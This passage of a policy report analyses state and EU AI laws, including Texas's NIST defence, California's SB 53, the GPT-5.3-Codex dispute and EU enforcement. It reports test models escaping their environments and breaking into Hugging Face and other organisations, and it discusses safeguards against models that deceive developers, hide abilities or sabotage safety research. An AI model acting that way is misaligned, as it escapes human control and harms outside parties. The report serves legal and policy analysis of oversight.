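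- feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave
- following guidelines from the relevant state agencies
- an internal review process, if the company also "substantially complies" with the profile or another recognised framework

The reference to NIST applies only to internal review. A developer relying on it would therefore need to show that it had a review process, that the process found the violation, and that the company substantially complied with the current profile or an equivalent. Extensive NIST documentation wouldn't help if the reviewers had missed the violation.

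A developer whose red team had found the violation, however, wouldn't need the file. The feedback provision is broader still. Read literally, it might cover a company that first learned of the violation from a customer complaint, and that company would then have little need to prove compliance with NIST's profile.

The act gives everyone a rebuttable presumption that they used reasonable care, whether or not they follow a framework, though Driscoll also describes this presumption as one that companies receive for complying with the NIST framework. The provision is odd because nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care, and it may be left over from the earlier, Colorado-style bill.

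The defence leaves much for courts to settle. The act doesn't specify how many of the profile's 200-odd suggested actions, or which ones, amount to substantial compliance, or the date on which the company must comply. If NIST publishes a new edition between the violation and the trial, a court will have to choose which edition applies.

The text of the defence also doesn't require the company to stop the violation after discovering it. A court would probably be reluctant to protect a company that knowingly carried on, but it would have to find grounds outside the defence for refusing.

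A defence about discovery is also hard to combine with prohibitions about intent, since companies don't normally discover their own intentions. The defence makes more sense for a large firm where one team did something the rest of the company didn't know about. It also fits the act's provision on biometric data, which brings in an existing Texas law on getting consent before capturing things like fingerprints and voiceprints. A company could easily break that law by accident and find out later.

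### Montana's duty to consider

Montana's SB 212, the Right to Compute Act, mainly protects the right to own and use computing resources from government restriction. Any restriction must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. One section covers AI that controls critical infrastructure facilities.

That section was originally much stricter. The Montana Legislature's marked-up version of the bill shows struck-out text that provided for returning the infrastructure to human control within a reasonable time. The text also would have required operators to test and annually review a risk policy with a fallback mechanism, so that the facility could keep running without the AI. Legislators replaced these duties with a requirement for a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers the latest version of the AI RMF or another recognised standard.

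The remaining duty is light. Operators must write the policy "after deploying the system", with no deadline, and a plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. SB 212 contains no penalty for failing to write the policy. It applies to AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", but doesn't define that term. It excludes chatbots and similar tools whose acceptable use policies prohibit unlawful content, a condition the major commercial chatbots generally meet.

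The law also miscites ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, as "ISO/IEC 4200", and the error remains in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). It probably has no practical effect, since the correct standard would still qualify as a recognised framework. But citing a standard by number, unlike copying its text, doesn't require legislators to look at it.

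### Bills in 2026

Fryc sorts the 2026 state bills that refer to outside standards into three groups. Bills on frontier models copy or extend California's approach. Illinois's SB 3312 and HB 4799 would go beyond disclosure and require developers to put in place a framework that takes outside standards into account. Officials who later write rules under these bills would also have to take those standards into account. Utah's HB 286, Tennessee's SB 2171, Nebraska's LB 1083 and Illinois's SB 3261 would require separate plans for public safety and child protection, and would also cover chatbot providers.

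These frontier bills refer to national standards, international standards or "industry-consensus best practices" without naming NIST or ISO. This wording doesn't depend on any one publisher, so it avoids the problem of an outdated edition. It also gives a court less guidance, because the parties would first have to establish what the industry's consensus was. In a field with only a few leading developers, those developers would largely determine that consensus.

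Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would follow Texas in offering a defence, but against product liability claims. To qualify, developers would have to test and audit their systems in line with industry best practices and give the state attorney general a data sheet describing each system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and red-teaming results. Businesses that only use AI could qualify more easily, with a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

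The remaining group of bills concerns automated decisions about people and combines duties with protections, much as Colorado's original act did. It includes Washington's HB 2157 and New York's S 1169. The New York bill would require developers and deployers to follow a policy that conforms with the AI RMF or another standard chosen by the state's attorney general. Most of the other bills leave open who decides which standards count, as the Texas act does.

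### Whether the defences reward paperwork

A company can write policies, assign roles and log risks without making its product any safer. If the law rewards companies for keeping such records, they may focus their effort on the records. AI frameworks seem especially vulnerable to this, because a firm that sets its own risk tolerance high could follow the process carefully and still release a dangerous product.

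Two pieces of legal advice on the Texas act give the objection some support, because a company could follow both without changing its model. Driscoll recommends that companies start keeping records now, organised by the categories of information that the attorney general can demand, and warns that a company with nothing on file has no defence. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) similarly treats those categories as guidance on which records to keep.

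Records are useful in themselves. An attorney general can't easily investigate an AI system if its developer never wrote down how it performed or what its known limitations were. A written risk assessment also makes it harder for managers to claim later that nobody had warned them.

The better argument for the Texas defence is that it gives companies less reason to avoid looking for their own violations. A company that looks creates records that the state can demand and use against it, so without some protection, its lawyers might reasonably advise it not to look very hard. The act offers that protection to companies that find a violation, including through testing, but not to those that merely have compliant policies.

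This is a good reason to protect internal review, but a weaker one for the defence as Texas drafted it. The defence would be easier to justify if a company had to fix what it found to qualify. The 60-day cure period does reward companies for fixing problems, but it is a separate provision, and a company that misses the deadline can still raise the defence.

The proposed liability bills look stronger on this point, because developers would have to carry out tests, describe the steps they took to reduce the risks they found, and send the results to the state. Montana's law is the most open to the objection, since it requires only a policy written after deployment. These arguments are based on the wording of the bills and laws. Evidence would require comparing companies that rely on such defences with similar companies that don't, and there was hardly time for that in the Texas act's first year.

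### Which companies the laws reach

The Texas act applies to anyone who develops an AI system offered in Texas or deploys one for use there. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it covers frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic on the same terms as a small company selling a recruitment tool. But it doesn't require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, and the attorney general can't collect penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, even if its developer has found that it helps with cyberattacks.

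The Generative AI Profile addresses some severe risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons. A frontier developer that followed it to secure the Texas defence might therefore do some relevant safety work. The defence probably adds little incentive, because the largest developers already publish safety frameworks covering those risks, and it protects them only against the violations listed in the act. A company's own safety framework would probably not count as "nationally or internationally recognized", at least until others had adopted it.

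Montana's law applies only to organisations that use AI in critical infrastructure, and S.B. 1964 only to the Texas public sector. Neither law imposes a duty on the company that trained the model, though either may affect developers indirectly if their customers start requesting documentation. The statutes that single out frontier developers, in California and New York, refer to standards in general terms. So the laws that cite NIST by name apply mostly to businesses and agencies that use AI, or to developers of every size.

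### Whether anyone has used the defence

By June 2026, according to Driscoll, nobody had faced a lawsuit or penalty under the Texas act. This is weak evidence that companies were complying. The act's investigative demands depend on a complaint made through an online system, which the attorney general had until 1 September 2026 to open. Attorney General Ken Paxton was also already pursuing AI companies under older law.

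In September 2024, before the AI act existed, Paxton's office reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI company, under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The company had to disclose how it measured accuracy and give customers documentation of its training data, intended uses and known limitations. Driscoll points out that these terms closely match the information the state can now demand under the AI act. Texas had obtained much of that documentation without a law that mentioned NIST.

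Paxton used the consumer law again on 23 October 2026, in a suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The petition has two counts, one under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and one under a Texas law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Neither is under the AI act, although Paxton accuses ChatGPT of promoting self-harm, which is close to conduct the act prohibits. The NIST defence applies only to actions under the AI act, so OpenAI can't use it.

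Paxton evidently chose the consumer law over the AI act because it made for an easier case. Under the AI act, he would have had to give OpenAI 60 days to fix the problem first, and to prove that the company intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm. The consumer law has a lower threshold of proof, as Driscoll notes, but its penalties are smaller. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, which is the minimum for a curable violation under the AI act.

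If that preference holds, the Texas defence may stay untested for a long time, even if many companies prepare to use it. The OpenAI suit also shows how much further the state can try to go without using the AI act. Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton wants the court to block minors' access to ChatGPT and to make OpenAI get approval from a court-appointed evaluator for any new model. NIST's voluntary profile requires neither measure.

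## State laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks

Texas rewards companies for following a document that NIST wrote, while California has given legal force to documents that AI companies write for themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties from any that don't.

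Most of those developers had already promised as much. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American AI companies pledged to maintain and follow safety frameworks, according to Gallagher's essay for the watchdog group the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Political support for such pledges has since weakened. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that international meetings have shifted from safety towards investment and adoption, and that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

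State law now gives the pledges an independent legal basis. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describe published frameworks as an existing "industry best practice" and cite developers' uneven reporting as the reason for making them compulsory.

Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for recommendations. SB 53 is based on their June 2025 report. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047's.

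### Duties, deadlines and penalties

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The framework duty applies only to "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new company with a huge model but no sales would be exempt until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

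The law covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The self-harm allegations in Texas's suit against OpenAI would fall well outside this definition.

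A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, and the security of unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover risks from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The statute sets no minimum for any of these subjects. The developer picks its own thresholds and safeguards, and must then "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework.

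Several other duties come with deadlines:

- When it releases a new or substantially modified model, or earlier, a developer must publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
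- Within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", a developer must report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, and has 30 days to publish any material change along with a justification.

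A large developer is liable for a missing or deficient document, an unreported incident, a false statement about its risks or compliance, or a failure to follow its own framework. The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company released a model without a safeguard it had promised, a court would have to decide whether it broke the law once or on every day the model was available. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no civil penalty under it if they don't comply.

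### How outside standards gain force

The framework must explain the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards, and a developer could presumably comply by explaining that it uses very few. But developers must follow their own frameworks, so one that says it tests its models according to the AI RMF has to do so. The company, rather than the legislature, then incorporates the AI RMF by reference and chooses whether to follow a fixed edition or the latest one.

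A developer can also remove a citation from its own framework by revising the framework and publishing its reasons, but it cannot remove Texas's citation of NIST's profile this way.

Federal guidance on incident reporting could enter California law more directly. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer can then choose to meet those standards instead of the state's, but violates SB 53 if it fails to meet them. Federal guidance that was not binding on its own would then be enforceable against developers that opted in.

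This offers little shelter to guidance that Washington later weakens, because the office must revoke the designation once the document stops meeting the conditions.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied much of SB 53, including its computing and revenue thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment with those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

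The table draws on California's statute, New York's amending bill (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)) and Illinois's engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the same penalties and audit date for the signed Illinois law.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
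|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
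| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |

New York creates a new office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, which large developers fund. The office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. New York also requires slightly more of the framework itself, which must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, rather than just how it "approaches" them, as in California.

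In Illinois, the auditor must have access to unredacted documents. It can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process for whistleblowers, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, all of which California's SB 53 already requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) overstates the difference between the two states when it presents these requirements as making the Illinois whistleblower rules stronger.

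### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with it, treats the model as "High" in cybersecurity under OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. That rating is for models that remove existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks at scale, and OpenAI had never given it to a model before. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was that capable, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three cyber evaluations.

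OpenAI had committed in the framework not to release a High-rated model until safeguards were in place, as Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the launch. It listed several safeguards against customer misuse, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities. The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, which are supposed to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research.

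The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke its own framework and SB 53 by not implementing these safeguards before release. The group argued that the High cybersecurity rating alone made them compulsory. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and had used that phrase in the system card to clarify it.

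OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The company argued that the model had completed the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations or in the judgement of OpenAI's internal experts. OpenAI had also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

Several critics rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found the wording clear, and Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

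The system card gives that last argument some support, because in it OpenAI credits GPT-5.3-Codex with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". But this describes how the model handles long tasks, and a model can work for hours under supervision without being able to manage on its own.

Ambiguity in OpenAI's framework would help the company more against a charge of making a false statement than against a charge of failing to follow the framework. Under SB 53, a false statement about compliance is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That would help OpenAI defend its system card statement that it was "activating the associated safeguards". The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so a court would have to decide what the framework meant.

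Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and SB 53 says its terms should be construed liberally. But a framework isn't a contract, and a judge might hesitate to penalise a company over wording that could reasonably be read either way.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws, but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Nobody else can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project couldn't force a ruling. Gallagher, writing after 20 March, still complained that companies weren't following their own rules and that "no one is making them".

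The dispute over further safeguards arose because OpenAI applied a precautionary rating to a model that might not have met the criteria for it. If such a rating brings legal duties, a company has a reason to wait for proof that a model meets the criteria before applying it.

### Why SB 53 missed the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced containment failures that summer, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

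California said that the OpenAI incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
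- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion can qualify only if the model deceived its own developer. A model that finds a hole in its test environment and attacks another company may not have deceived anyone.

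SB 53 does reach unreleased models in other ways. The framework must cover internal use, and a large developer has to follow it whether or not anybody is hurt. Fortune (2026) reported that after the July incident, some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The Midas Project had asked about the same safeguards in February. If the framework required them and OpenAI didn't have them, the attorney general could sue without showing that a critical safety incident had occurred.

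*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside both the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. That seems right about disclosure but may be too broad about enforcement.

On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to Constantin, it was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that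 models could not circumvent a company's internal controls.

The proposed definition fits the Hugging Face incident closely. It would exclude a model that copied its weights to a rented server or quietly sabotaged its developer's research, although the request on internal controls might cover some of these cases. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom had made a mistake in choosing the narrower law.

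The New York and Illinois laws probably wouldn't have required a report of the break-in either. They use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident, and a 72-hour deadline makes no difference if an event falls outside that definition. New York's new office may be able to close the gap by adding reporting requirements, but SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions each year, but "critical safety incident" isn't among them.

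### Lowering the standard without breaking the law

A large developer that finds its framework inconvenient can rewrite it without any official's approval. The company must publish a justification, but the justification doesn't have to be convincing. It has 30 days after making the change to publish it, so the public may learn of a weaker rule only after the company has adopted it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 amounts to choosing "a voluntary safety plan", being honest about it and changing it as needed.

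A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legally binding document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. By Gallagher's account, the document California could enforce didn't change when Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development from its voluntary policy in February 2026.

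The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so its description needs some caution, but company lawyers do have good reason to prefer vague promises. A specific promise carried little risk when nobody could enforce it, whereas now each one is a possible violation.

Developers even have some say over when they must publish a new transparency report, because they explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has been substantially modified. In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning benchmark. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model and that its existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety tests, which supported the launch.

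Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days later and gave it a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean that people used the model for a week before they could see its safety documentation.

Leaving so much to the companies has some justification. John Bailey's report on the three state laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Developers also need to be able to amend their frameworks for good reasons. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules because of its agents' breakouts, and a law that froze the earlier text would have hindered those changes.

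When a developer publishes its safety framework, outsiders can see when the developer retreats from it. The Midas Project could bring its complaint because OpenAI had published both its framework and its system card, and anyone could compare them. OpenAI was already publishing such documents before SB 53, but the law made a discrepancy between them a possible violation.

The ban on false statements covers any materially false or misleading statement a frontier developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk, whether or not it appears in the framework. A company could therefore be liable for claiming in a voluntary policy that it runs a safety test it has abandoned, even if its compliance document never mentions the test. The ban doesn't stop a company from dropping the test and admitting it, and a cautious company may respond by disclosing less.

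Whistleblowers matter more in California than they would under a law that required audits. SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Enforcement will therefore depend on media reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's own suspicions.

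The special whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

Once one of those employees shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves, still protects other employees. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers that the company is ignoring its framework can report that as a violation of SB 53. But the engineer lacks the special protection for reporting a serious danger that breaks no rule, which is the situation a weak framework creates.

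The replies therefore work better against a company that breaks its framework than against one that weakens it. Even a company that breaks its framework faces little financial threat. Gallagher points out that OpenAI was valued at $730 billion when the maximum penalty was $1 million per violation. A court's finding that a company had broken a safety promise might worry its customers and investors more than the penalty would, but that effect is hard to predict.

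From 2028, the Illinois audits should make breaches easier to detect. They will do less about weak promises because, as Gallagher argues, an auditor who checks a company against an undemanding framework will probably find that it complied.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a bargain. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, and in return it gets evidence that can inform later policy and a chance to verify the companies' claims. One of the report's contributors has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, so its writers aren't entirely detached from the law's implementation.

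So far, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It requires no audits or inspections, and companies write their own summaries for the state. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as something California has yet to decide. SB 53 doesn't expressly empower any official to set minimum contents, but it defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks, and a large developer is liable if it fails to publish a compliant one. The attorney general could argue that a few pages of general intentions contain no protocols and therefore don't count.

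New York's requirement for detail will make that argument easier to make there from January 2027. If developers publish one framework for both states, New York's wording could also raise the standard in California.

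## The EU code of practice and European technical standards

The European Union planned its main voluntary AI documents to accompany a binding law. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, states many duties in general terms and lets companies use more detailed documents to show that they meet them. Providers of general-purpose models can use a code of practice published in July 2025. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, European standards bodies are supposed to supply technical specifications called harmonised standards.

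### How the Act uses voluntary documents

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and to have a copyright policy. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's drafters said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face these extra duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

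Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that it was adequate for demonstrating compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. But the code's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

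A harmonised standard has a stronger effect. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed under the Act to meet the requirements the standard covers. Companies may still ignore the standard and prove compliance another way. Washington's HB 2157 would give the AI RMF a similar effect.

The code works like a static reference because a company signs a particular edition. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any update. This avoids the problem, seen in Texas, of approving text before it is written. However, signatories also promise to keep their safety frameworks "state-of-the-art", so they may have to do more as the field improves, even without a new edition.

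### The safety and security chapter

Most of the systemic risk chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) resembles developers' frontier safety frameworks. The chapter takes the basic structure of those documents and adds deadlines, required contents and a regulator to receive them.

| Duty | Earlier company practice | What the code adds |
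|---|---|---|
| Written framework | Anthropic published one in 2023, and other developers followed | An unredacted copy for the AI Office within five business days, and an assessment at least every 12 months |
| Risk thresholds | Anthropic and OpenAI tied safeguards to levels of capability | Reasons for the thresholds, and estimates of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far |
| Model evaluations | Developers tested major models before release | Lighter tests at set points throughout the model's life, and a full risk assessment before release |
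| Incident reports | Disclosure was largely up to the company | Reports to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Before releasing a model, a developer identifies its systemic risks. These must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer then analyses each risk, using model tests and outside information such as incident databases, and decides whether the risk is acceptable under criteria in its framework. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

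Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits the cybersecurity category more easily than it fits California's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires injury or enormous damage.

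Developers still write their own acceptance criteria, so the code has some of the weakness of California's SB 53. But they have to justify those criteria, and the AI Office can use the term "state-of-the-art" as an outside standard for judging them. Signatories must record what they change in their frameworks and why. Each signatory's regular assessment must also cover any failure to follow its framework, and a near miss that points to unacceptable risk can bring that assessment forward.

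### Who signed

In September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek weren't on the list.

Meta publicly refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

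The list of signatories to the EU code of practice has shrunk since August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26. Accexible, a small firm on an earlier version of the European Commission's list, is among those missing. The departures are weak evidence about frontier AI, because the large developers that signed at the start are all still listed.

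A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code. Meta, which refused to sign, may therefore still have to compare its measures with the code. The European Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

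*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission made signing the easier option, but Meta declined and can still sell in Europe, so the US administration overstated the case when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### Enforcement since August 2026

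The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists these powers by article: the Commission can demand information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

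The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a further regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, that covers practical matters such as how providers must give access to a model and how they can respond before the Commission fines them.

Staffing is a more obvious constraint than legal authority. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. The code's drafters had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit alone.

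The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed on 31 July that its own models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

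Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

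The Commission has made sterner threats in public. In September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not found either company in breach or imposed any fines.

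Any case would raise a difficult question about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argues that the exemption clearly covers these incidents. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act can apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, and pointed out that Hugging Face has European customers. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reports both positions.

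The code is broader than the Act as Scannell reads it. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. If Scannell is right, the Commission can't fine them for breaking that part of the code alone. That part would then remain soft law, even though the code is attached to the Act.

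### The Digital Omnibus and the late standards

The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to deliver the harmonised standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Companies therefore risked having to comply from August 2026 without the standards that were supposed to explain how.

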